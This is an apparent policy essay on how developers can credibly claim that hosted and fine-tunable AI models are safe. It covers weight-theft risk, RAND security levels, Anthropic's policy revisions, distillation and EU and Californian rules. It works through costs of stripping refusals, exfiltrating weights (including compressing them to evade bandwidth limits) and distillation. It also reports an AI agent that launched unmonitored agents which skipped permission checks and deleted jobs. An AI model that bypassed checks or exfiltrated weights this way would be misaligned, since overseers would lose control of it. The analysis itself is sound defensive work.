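FAR.AI researchers Murphy, Bowen and their co-authors call for a formal argument that a fine-tunable model could not cause severe harm even if every safeguard failed. This requires claiming that the model lacks the capability to cause such harm, and developers of the strongest models can no longer claim that for some kinds of harm. Taken literally, the demand would rule out fine-tuning services for those models.

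A less strict rule is to assume that customers can remove the refusals, and to claim only what the remaining safeguards have achieved in tests. This is reasonable for a provider that really does run its filters on every customised model and can withdraw any of them. With invented figures, its claim might read:

> We assume that customers can train this model to stop refusing. An outside team that knew how our safeguards worked spent $50,000 fine-tuning the model and attacking it through our service. The team found no method that gave useful answers to more than a tenth of our test questions about biological weapons. The same filters run on every customised version, and customers can't turn them off. We will block any serious jailbreak within three days of learning of it. Twelve vetted laboratories have exemptions from some filters, and this claim doesn't cover their use. The claim expires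 on 1 June, or earlier if we change the model or the filters.

A provider that doesn't offer fine-tuning can leave out the first sentence and the customised versions. It should still give the results of a test in which the model's refusals had failed, since a jailbreak can also make them fail temporarily. The limit is a tenth because some successes are almost inevitable, and the provider would have to explain why that many answers wouldn't be enough to cause the harm. If a single answer would be enough, the limit would have to be zero.

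### Who answers for a customised model

The provider should be responsible for the claim that customers can't use its service to get serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it chooses whether to offer fine-tuning, runs the filters and can withdraw an altered model. It can't excuse a failure by saying that a customer removed the refusals, since researchers have shown since 2023 that customers can do this.

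The customer chooses the training examples, the purpose and the users, so it should be responsible for how the product behaves in ordinary use, such as whether a tutoring product for schools gives students harmful advice. It can't rely on the provider's published refusal rate, which describes a different version of the model, and has to test its own version after every round of training. A customer who deliberately trains a model to cause harm is responsible for that too, but the provider must still have working filters.

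This division works only if each side tells the other what it needs to know. A business customer can't judge its own product if the provider changes a filter or a safety test without notice. The provider may be unable to trace an attack to one person if the customer doesn't pass on user identifiers, but a provider that makes those identifiers optional can't fairly blame the customer for leaving them out.

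## Protecting the weights when a claim depends on safeguards

If a model is dangerous once someone removes its safety training, a safety claim that relies on filters, monitoring and account checks holds only against people who can't steal the weights, so the claim is no stronger than the developer's security.

In terms of money, an attacker will take the cheaper of two routes:

cost of misuse = min(C_service, C_theft + C_strip + C_run)

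C_service is the cost of getting past the safeguards on the hosted model. The other three terms are the costs of stealing the weights, removing the refusals and running the copy. Suppose a criminal group would need $1 million to get past a developer's filters. If the same group could steal the weights for $200,000, remove the refusals for $1,200 and rent hardware for $20,000, it would need only about $221,000, and better filters wouldn't raise that amount.

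This reasoning doesn't apply to a model that is harmless even without its safety training, and it matters less if anyone can download an equally capable open model. It matters most for the strongest hosted models, including those that Anthropic treats as able to significantly help with known weapons.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers of a certain grade, and all weaker ones, whether they attack digitally or physically.

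| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
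| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels differ in more than money. State agencies also have hacking tools and access to other organisations' systems that they built up over years, and they may be able to put legal pressure on a supplier or an employee's family. A developer therefore can't get from level 3 to level 4 just by buying ten times as much of the same protection.

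### How a developer protects weights

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights. For example, a second employee has to approve requests for access. Staff computers run only approved software, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold weights. Staff with special privileges on the cloud systems must log in again every hour. The network rejects sensitive operations from outside approved locations, so a stolen password is of little use on a hacker's own machine.

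Another control limits how fast data can leave. It works because weights are large and text is small: a server can answer many customers over a connection that would take weeks to carry the model itself. For an assumed file of two terabytes, the time to copy it out is

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits / speed

At 10 gigabits per second, copying the weights takes about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, it takes 18.5 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But a thief could cut that to under five days by first compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4, with some loss of quality. A bandwidth limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

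Each additional site that holds a copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a developer with five sites would have a 4.9% chance of at least one theft that year, and a developer with 20 sites would have an 18% chance. Over three years, the second developer's chance would be 45%. Anthropic expects its own exposure to grow as it adds computing from providers whose security varies, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's account of the company's second risk report.

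### Thresholds and the security they trigger

Several developers have policies that define dangerous levels of ability and the protection a model needs when it reaches one. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1, April 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025). "ASL-3" is the set of protections Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4.

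| Developer | Threshold | Required protection for the weights | Attackers left out | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, own plan | Significant help with known or novel chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | States that target the company, about ten groups with state-like resources, sophisticated insiders | When a model reaches the threshold |
| Anthropic, own plan | AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Research projects on security, and logs of all critical development work | No standard set | When Anthropic observes or expects the doubling |
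| Anthropic, advice to the industry | Novel weapons, or AI doubles the pace | Roughly RAND level 4 | The most determined states; developers bound by a shared safety regime | At the same thresholds |
| OpenAI | "High" | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard | None named | Before release |
| OpenAI | "Critical" | Stronger controls, which OpenAI had yet to define | None named | During development |
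| Google DeepMind | Serious help with weapons or cyberattacks | RAND level 2, as a recommendation | Crime syndicates, insiders, states | When a model reaches the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | AI speeds up AI research, or automates it | RAND level 3 or 4, as a recommendation | States at level 3; the most determined states at level 4 | When a model reaches the threshold |
| Meta | "High" or "Critical" | Access for a small group only, with protection against theft | None named | During development; Meta doesn't release the model |

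To guard against models that could help with weapons, Google DeepMind recommended defences against a lone professional, while Anthropic aims to stop organised criminals, whose budget is a hundred times larger. Saying only that both companies "strengthened security at the biology threshold" would leave out this difference.

The OpenAI and Meta entries are harder to judge because neither framework specifies which attackers its security should stop. A developer can truthfully report that it met its own standard, but outsiders can't tell from that whether a crime syndicate could still steal the weights. Meta's framework also limits its strictest protection, for "Critical" models, to what is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so the protection could be too weak for the danger without breaking the policy.

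Weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, so it makes sense for the duty to protect them to begin with the first saved copy that could be dangerous, which may come in the middle of training. A developer may use a new model internally for months before release, often with fewer filters than customers get, and some of the strongest models are never released. A security standard that starts at release would not cover this internal use. Release is a sensible starting point for requiring refusals and filters, since they protect against misuse by customers.

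### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published its policy first, in September 2023, and has revised it more openly than most developers have revised theirs, so its successive versions are the best record of how security promises change as models improve.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of the changes. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It made what Anthropic called a minor revision to a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state had recruited them.

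How minor it was depends on who counts as sophisticated. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access instead of skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, this could include staff at the cloud companies that run those systems. The policy doesn't give a number, and its critics and defenders have argued over how many people the definition covers. Whatever the number, these people could steal the weights most easily.

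*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published that month in *Obsolete*, a publication about AI, raised a different objection. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its next level, ASL-4, before it had models that needed ASL-3, but it released Opus 4 without having done so. Anthropic had removed the promise in an earlier revision of the policy. A marked-up copy showed the removal, but the list of changes did not highlight it.

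Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to have at least ASL-4 security if AI ever dramatically accelerated AI progress. That level of security was meant to protect the weights from states. The requirement applied to storing a model as well as deploying it, so the company couldn't avoid it by keeping a model private.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced this structure. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that some of the recommendations for the industry were unilateral commitments under the old policy. Protection against states is the most important of these former commitments for weight security. Anthropic has promised to follow the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

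Later versions made smaller changes and kept the recommendations to the industry. In April, version 3.1 clarified that the research threshold meant doubling the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, ask for outside reviews of its risk reports. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current on 2 December.

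### The argument over version 3

Anthropic justifies the split by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do together. If one company paused development to build defences against state attackers while the others continued, the company with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

For weight security, the argument has some force. A state that wants a powerful model can steal from whichever developer is easiest to rob, so the more similar the developers' models are, the less any one company's security achieves. If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches level 4, the state will steal from one of the other two. The first company will have spent a great deal to protect its own weights, but the state will still have an equally capable model.

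But the leading models aren't interchangeable, and the developer with the best one has the most to lose from theft. A company can also keep training and selling models while it improves security, which it couldn't do during a pause. Strict security slows research, because people wait for approvals and can't use convenient tools, but less than a pause would. The collective-action argument is therefore a much better reason for giving up an unconditional promise to stop than for having no target date for level 4.

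Anthropic also found its old lists of required controls too rigid. This is plausible, since a fixed list can force a company to maintain a control that no longer helps. But an auditor can easily check a list, while a commitment to "maintain or improve" protection is hard to check unless someone outside the company knows what the protection was like before.

Commentators have praised the openness that came with version 3 but criticised the level of protection. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz calls himself a big fan of the report because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures that it didn't have to. He objects, though, that Anthropic was "still only taking ASL-3 precautions" when the theft of its unreleased "Model 2" would be extremely bad. Both points are fair. A company that states which thieves it can't stop has made a better safety claim than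 one that promises "industry-leading security", but it still has to address the threat those thieves pose.

### What the November declaration requires

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that the declaration appeared in an amended prospectus for investors and was based on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the prospectus concerns the direction of the company's research.

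The policy allows for this, because the threshold counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. For security, though, the declaration requires less than a reader might suppose. Under the terms in version 3.1, it triggers two security duties for the company:

- **Research:** complete significant "moonshot" projects that look for unconventional ways to protect weights from the world's best-resourced attackers.
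- **Logging:** keep central records of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems.

Neither goal sets a RAND security level, and work on the first had already begun. In April, Anthropic announced that it had launched the projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The company must also publish a risk report on its progress, with at least one outside review.

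The recommendation to the industry at the same threshold is far stricter. It calls for a strong argument that stolen weights won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, even if a top state backs the thief. Anthropic thinks this would probably take security at about RAND level 4. The recommendation also calls for protection against malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive.

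Under version 2.2, a similar finding would have required Anthropic to have security designed to stop states. The two thresholds are not identical, because the older one measured growth in effective computing, but both describe roughly two years of progress in one year. By the time Anthropic reached that point, it had dropped its promise of such security. A developer that now cited the policy as evidence that its weights were safe from a state would be relying on the wrong column of the table.

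There is still a case for the new duties. No developer knows how to keep a model useful to thousands of employees and customers while protecting it from a thousand-person state operation, so research may help more than a promise nobody could keep. The logs could also catch an insider, a threat ASL-3 doesn't cover. But research won't protect Anthropic's strongest models until someone applies the results, and a thief could steal the weights before then.

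### How secure the weights are now

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The report, described in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relied on two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the risks they describe, and that governments should require more.

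Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, because an outsider can't see how well a company monitors its staff or whether the two-person rule has exceptions, and so could set the grade too high or too low.

The objection matters less for the main conclusion, because Anthropic had already conceded that conclusion. In its August risk report, Anthropic left sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) out of scope, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, meets that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that these companies can't reliably stop a capable state. It is weaker on whether they fully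 reach level 3, which also matters because that level is meant to stop criminals.

Known incidents give mixed evidence about weight security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude. Breaking into a company does not by itself give an attacker its weights, which should sit behind further barriers. But a team of three is much smaller than the group level 3 is meant to stop, and many criminals can get the same tool.

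In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to Anthropic's models. The key worked for about two weeks and gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody reached the weights. For a claim about undetected access, the two weeks of access are more relevant than the response time.

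In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other, unmonitored agents that skipped permission checks. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. It believes this was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An agent with that much freedom has the access of a sophisticated insider, and ASL-3 doesn't cover theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of such clusters.

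Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic's August report redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without identifying which six. Publishing weak points would help thieves, so some secrecy is justified. A developer could give the unredacted report to a trusted tester and publish only the tester's conclusion about each class of attacker.

### One claim and three thieves

The developer of version 3.1 from the earlier examples knows that the model could give useful help with making a chemical weapon if someone removed its safeguards. It announces, "Our safeguards prevent people from using version 3.1 to make chemical weapons." Suppose its security is at level 3 in most respects but, like ASL-3, doesn't cover threats from people with access to the weights.

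| Thief | A likely route to the weights | Security needed | Does the claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | Stolen passwords, or malware on an employee's computer | Level 3 | Probably, if tests support the rating |
| Insider with access | Copies the weights slowly, or persuades a colleague to approve a request | Level 3 with strict limits on trusted staff | No |
| State | Unknown software flaws, a recruited employee and a tampered supplier, used together | Level 4 or 5 | No |

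The thieves also differ in what they would do with the weights. A criminal group might sell copies, which would let people with no hacking skill use the model. An insider might publish the weights in protest or sell them to a single buyer. A capable state can already make chemical weapons without AI, and would have good reason to keep the weights to itself. Theft by a state is the hardest to stop, but it may add the least to the risk from chemical weapons, provided the state doesn't lose the weights in turn. The same isn't true of cyberattacks, because a state could use thousands of copies at once.

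For each thief, a developer can multiply the chance of a theft by the chance that the theft leads to a catastrophe. The figures here are invented.

| Thief | Chance of theft in a year | Chance that theft leads to a catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 1% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Insider with access | 0.5% | 20% | 0.1% |
| State | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | | | About 0.5% |

If the developer had promised to keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, the total risk would be five times that limit. Even perfect protection against criminals would reduce it only to 0.3%, and each of the other two thieves alone would pose a risk at or above the limit. Nobody can estimate these chances well, but writing them down makes it harder to dismiss a thief as "out of scope".

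With invented test results, an honest version of the claim might read:

> The safeguards on our service stopped every attacker in the tests we describe. They can't prevent misuse of a stolen copy, which could be of useful help to someone making a chemical weapon. An outside team with $1 million and six months tried to steal the weights by any route open to a criminal group, and failed. We don't claim to stop an employee who has access to the weights, or a government that targets us. The claim expires on 1 June, or as soon as we have reason to think someone has copied the weights.

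This is much less comforting than the original sentence. A customer or regulator who needs protection against the other two thieves can see that this protection is missing and ask for better security or a model that lacks the ability.

One failed attempt to steal the weights is also limited evidence that they are secure. The team might have succeeded with another month or a different employee to deceive, and its test doesn't cover sites that the developer opens later. Repeated tests by different teams would help. So would planting fake weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them, which Anthropic included in its 2024 plans.

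### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can acquire some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending the model a large number of requests and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic, as quoted by Mowshowitz, defines a distillation *attack* as the unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's output to train a separate model, by getting round controls such as regional restrictions.

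Weight security can't prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on the answers the original gives to its users. Two-person approval and bandwidth limits protect the weight file, which the attacker doesn't need. The new model has whatever safeguards its maker chooses to give it, so distillation can separate an ability from the safeguards around it much as theft does.

Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on tests of coding, hacking or biology in which the model works as an agent. Ten thousand is not a large number for a commercial service. Spread over 100 accounts, it is 100 transcripts each, which may look like ordinary use. If each transcript had 50,000 tokens of output at an assumed price of $25 per million, the whole collection would cost

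10,000 × 50,000 / 1,000,000 × $25 = $12,500

The attacker would also need a good model to start from and the computing power to train it. Many companies that could never break into a well-guarded data centre could still use this method.

A distilled model is an incomplete copy because it learns only from the original's outputs, whereas stolen weights contain everything the original learned. A weak model may also be unable to imitate a strong one. Filters help too, because an attacker can't train on answers that the service blocks. They probably help more for weapons than for hacking, which draws on the same skills as the ordinary programming that a service has to allow.

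Anthropic's main defence is to make its transcripts less useful for training. Since Claude Opus 4, customers have by default seen a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic also uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to shorten any passage of 50 to 500 tokens that Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls. Customers can still follow the work, but they don't see the step-by-step reasoning that would be most useful for training another model.

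To test these defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on real transcripts with and without them. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the August report, the rewriting protected only Fable 5, and a fault had weakened it on one route for a few days after launch. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone who deliberately tries to get round them. The defences also let customers see less of how the model reached its answer, so they have less chance of catching a mistake.

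Attackers do target the strongest models for distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, includes only one case involving Fable- or Mythos-class models, and that case was illicit distillation. In April, contractors obtained a key that gave them access to a withheld model for two weeks, though they did not take its weights. Mowshowitz thinks the most likely serious use of that key was also distillation.

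Anthropic expects theft of the weights to become relatively more attractive as it makes distillation harder and checks its customers more strictly. In the cost formula, these measures raise C_service and leave C_theft unchanged. A developer that restricts its service without also improving its security may therefore push the most capable attackers towards theft, which gives them a complete copy of the model.

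## What governments require and advise

A developer can truthfully tell a regulator about a safeguard that works on its own servers but is missing from every private copy of the model. So what matters most in any law or guide is whether it lets a developer take credit for a safeguard that users can remove. The documents differ on this point and in their legal force.

| Document | Legal force | Does a removable safeguard count? |
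|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Not in deciding whether the strictest rules apply, but possibly as a way to meet them |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, but an accepted way to comply with the Act | Only if it withstands the attacks that the mode of release makes possible |
| California's SB 53 | Binding law | The developer decides, but may not make materially misleading claims |
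| International AI Safety Report 2026 and 2026 Singapore Consensus | Expert advice | Not by itself for open weights, because attackers can fine-tune the model |
| Tiered release | Proposal | Only as far as the developer can demonstrate that the release is safe |

### Which models the EU's strictest rules cover

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of serious harm across the EU from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can add other models with equal capabilities or impact.

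According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect both the models and the machines that store them. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the class even though it passes the computing threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this argument can succeed if the developer shows that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Existing or planned safeguards, however strong, are not suitable grounds at this stage, because a model with safeguards still poses risks that someone has to keep assessing and reducing.

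To leave the class, a model has to lack a broad capability. A developer that filtered virology out of its training data could tell the Commission, which invites information about how developers selected their data. But a model that lacked only virology and otherwise matched the best models would probably stay in the class.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

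Developers who publish an open-weight model under a free and open-source licence can normally skip some paperwork, such as technical documentation for the authorities, unless the model has systemic risk. The guidelines let an open licence forbid uses that would seriously endanger the public. Such a clause may be useful against a company, but it is unlikely to stop someone planning a chemical attack.

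The Act also covers developers outside the EU if they offer a model there, and a free download can count. A foreign developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out the model's use and distribution in the EU. If a European company still builds a product on the weights and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small firm could therefore be responsible for a trillion-weight model that it didn't train and can't fully inspect.

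### What the Code of Practice asks of safeguards

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or which safeguards are good enough. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) fills in much of this. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others have to show compliance in other ways.

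The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which have published many of the best-known open-weight models, were not on the list. The EU AI Act still applies to any of their models on the EU market, but a regulator can't hold them to the Code's more specific commitments.

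The Code addresses removable safeguards more clearly than any of the laws do. Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaks and attempts to fine-tune the model. How they release the model affects what counts as sufficient, so the same safeguard can be good enough for a hosted model but not for an open one. The Code gives several examples of safeguards without ranking them, and the table applies the robustness test to four.

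| Safeguard | On a hosted service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Can count if tests show that the ability is missing | Can still count, though someone may retrain the model on the missing material |
| Filtering requests and answers | Can count while the filters run on every route | Users can leave the filters out |
| Training the model to refuse | Can count as one layer among several | Users can remove it cheaply |
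| Giving access to vetted users first | Can count | Stops working on the day of publication |

A developer would have great difficulty meeting this standard if it published the weights of a model with dangerous abilities and cited refusal training as the main protection. Public evidence shows that people can strip refusals from very large models for about $1,200 or less, so the developer couldn't reasonably call the model's refusals robust against fine-tuning.

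### Tests without safeguards

For risk assessment, Samwald and colleagues also define "model" to generally cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. This makes it harder for a developer to base its assessment on the released version alone. Their list of possible sources of risk includes how easily an attacker can remove a model's guardrails.

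Signatories to the Code commit to giving their testers adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Testers should have enough engineering help to notice refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. They should also have enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the developer's risk scenarios would, for example by fine-tuning it.

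That last requirement is sensible, but it leaves the developer a lot of discretion because the Code sets no minimum budget. If the developer's scenario assumes a novice with a few jailbreaks, the testers only have to match that novice. This would be the wrong attacker for an open-weight model, since a novice can download a copy whose safety training a professional has already removed. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, should therefore examine the choice of scenario before the scores.

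Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the AI Office a full report justifying the release. The report has to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully brought out the model's abilities, which is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured. It also has to state the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and allow a margin for abilities the tests missed and for safeguards that someone bypasses or switches off. A testable safety claim needs much the same things, but the public may see only a summary of the report.

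Signatories also commit to having independent evaluators test the model before release, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they give a suitable number of outside researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is valuable for hosted models, because outsiders otherwise see only what gets through the filters. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against researchers who follow basic rules, and they normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

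### Weight security and models already public

Signatories to the Code commit to protecting a model's weights from theft until they either publish the weights or securely delete them. They choose which thieves their security should stop, but must include insiders and a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Such a group is very close to level 3 on RAND's scale. Insiders under the Code include senior managers, researchers and AI systems that try to copy themselves out. Anthropic, which signed the Code, leaves sophisticated insiders out of its own ASL-3 standard, so meeting that standard alone would not obviously satisfy the Code.

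The Code doesn't name states, but signatories must also consider "other expected threat actors". A leading developer would find it hard to argue that theft by a state is unexpected.

This commitment exempts a model from protection if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief gains little by stealing it. But a model can be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, and the exemption doesn't specify whether the comparison is overall or task by task. A developer that wants to rely on it should compare the two models separately for each serious harm, after stripping the safeguards from both.

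Like DeepSeek's release tiers, the exemption depends on which models other companies have released. When one company publishes a stronger model, every developer with a weaker one can drop its security commitments under the Code.

A second shortcut applies to models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model that went through the full assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, unless there are other reasons to think its risks unacceptable. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. Access to the weights of another developer's open model would probably not be enough, because the developer would need all the information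 that a full assessment requires.

A developer couldn't easily use this shortcut to publish the weights of a model it had assessed only as a hosted service. The scores would be identical, but outsiders could now remove the safeguards. That is a known difference that could materially increase the risk.

### Who is responsible after a modification

Thousands of people modify open-weight models, so the EU needed a rule for when one of them takes on a developer's duties. The European Commission says this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, it uses computing power: the person who modifies a model becomes its provider if

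computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used for the original training

If the original figure is unknown and nobody outside can estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

Removing safeguards takes nowhere near that much. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, researchers attacked the filtered models with 305 million tokens of dangerous biology, after training them on 550 billion. Since the size of the models didn't change, the attack used roughly

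305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.06%

of the original computing. An attacker would need to do about 600 times as much training to cross the one-third line. Abliteration needs no training at all.

Removing a model's refusals could greatly change its systemic risk, which might make the person who removed them responsible under the general rule, but the computing guide strongly suggests that it would not. The Commission calls the guide "indicative", so it could depart from the guide. But it tells businesses in its FAQ that they become providers only above one third of the original model's training compute, and a business that relied on this would have reason to complain if the Commission later applied a different standard.

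The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a very large modification will alter the risk, so the person who makes one should take on the duties. This suggests that the original developer can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should answer for them. Cheap removal of refusals is about as foreseeable as a modification can be, so the developer should have included it in the assessment before release.

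A developer that publishes a model with systemic risk keeps its duties for that model after others modify it. A software company that fine-tunes the model for customer service, using 1% of the original compute, doesn't become its provider, although it may have other duties for the product it sells. A hobbyist who abliterates the model and uploads the result probably won't have a provider's duties either. If a criminal uses the hobbyist's copy, the criminal is guilty of the crime, but these rules required only the original developer to consider such misuse in advance.

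Fine-tuning services are a less clear case. The Commission says in a footnote that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, and gives fine-tuning through a provider's service as an example. Since the provider keeps the weights, it has another reason to treat customers' versions as its responsibility and keep its filters running on them.

If someone exceeds the one-third threshold when modifying a systemic-risk model, the new version also counts as a systemic-risk model. That person must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties, but the paperwork covers only the changes. The Commission expects few people to exceed the threshold for now.

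These requirements and recommendations don't establish who must compensate a victim. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when people modify open-weight models for harmful purposes.

### California's rule on misleading statements

California's SB 53 was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

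California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. An open-weight model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but not under California's law. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. Publishing weights counts as a release, because the law's definition includes making a model available for copying or modification.

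Unlike the Code, SB 53 doesn't require developers to test a model without its safeguards or to show that the safeguards withstand fine-tuning. If a company's framework omits such tests, its summary can omit them too. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security.

California instead relies partly on a ban on misleading claims. A frontier model developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

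This could matter a great deal for claims about refusals. Suppose a developer covered by the law publishes a model's weights and announces:

> Version 3.1 refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, so publishing it creates no catastrophic risk.

The first half may be accurate. The second half doesn't follow, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals, and the developer presumably knows this. A court might well call the sentence misleading as a whole, and the more evidence there is that removal is cheap, the harder it becomes to defend the statement as reasonable. A bare refusal rate with no conclusion attached would be a more difficult case. The developer would be on much safer ground with:

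> Version 3.1, as we published it, refused 99% of the requests in our test. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove these refusals. Our risk assessment therefore relies on separate tests, which we ran after removing the refusals.

The same applies to a company that says its filters "prevent" misuse of a hosted model when it knows some attackers could steal the weights.

The maximum penalty is modest, at $1 million. An analysis for the California Legislature records that lawmakers cut it from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's sales. Losing such a case might cost the company more through damage to its reputation.

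A discussion of the law, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, includes the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to say nothing about catastrophic risk, because a court might later find a statement misleading. The concern is reasonable for interviews and blog posts, which are voluntary. It applies less to the largest developers' frameworks and summaries, which the law requires them to publish. The good-faith exception should also protect a researcher who gives an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong.

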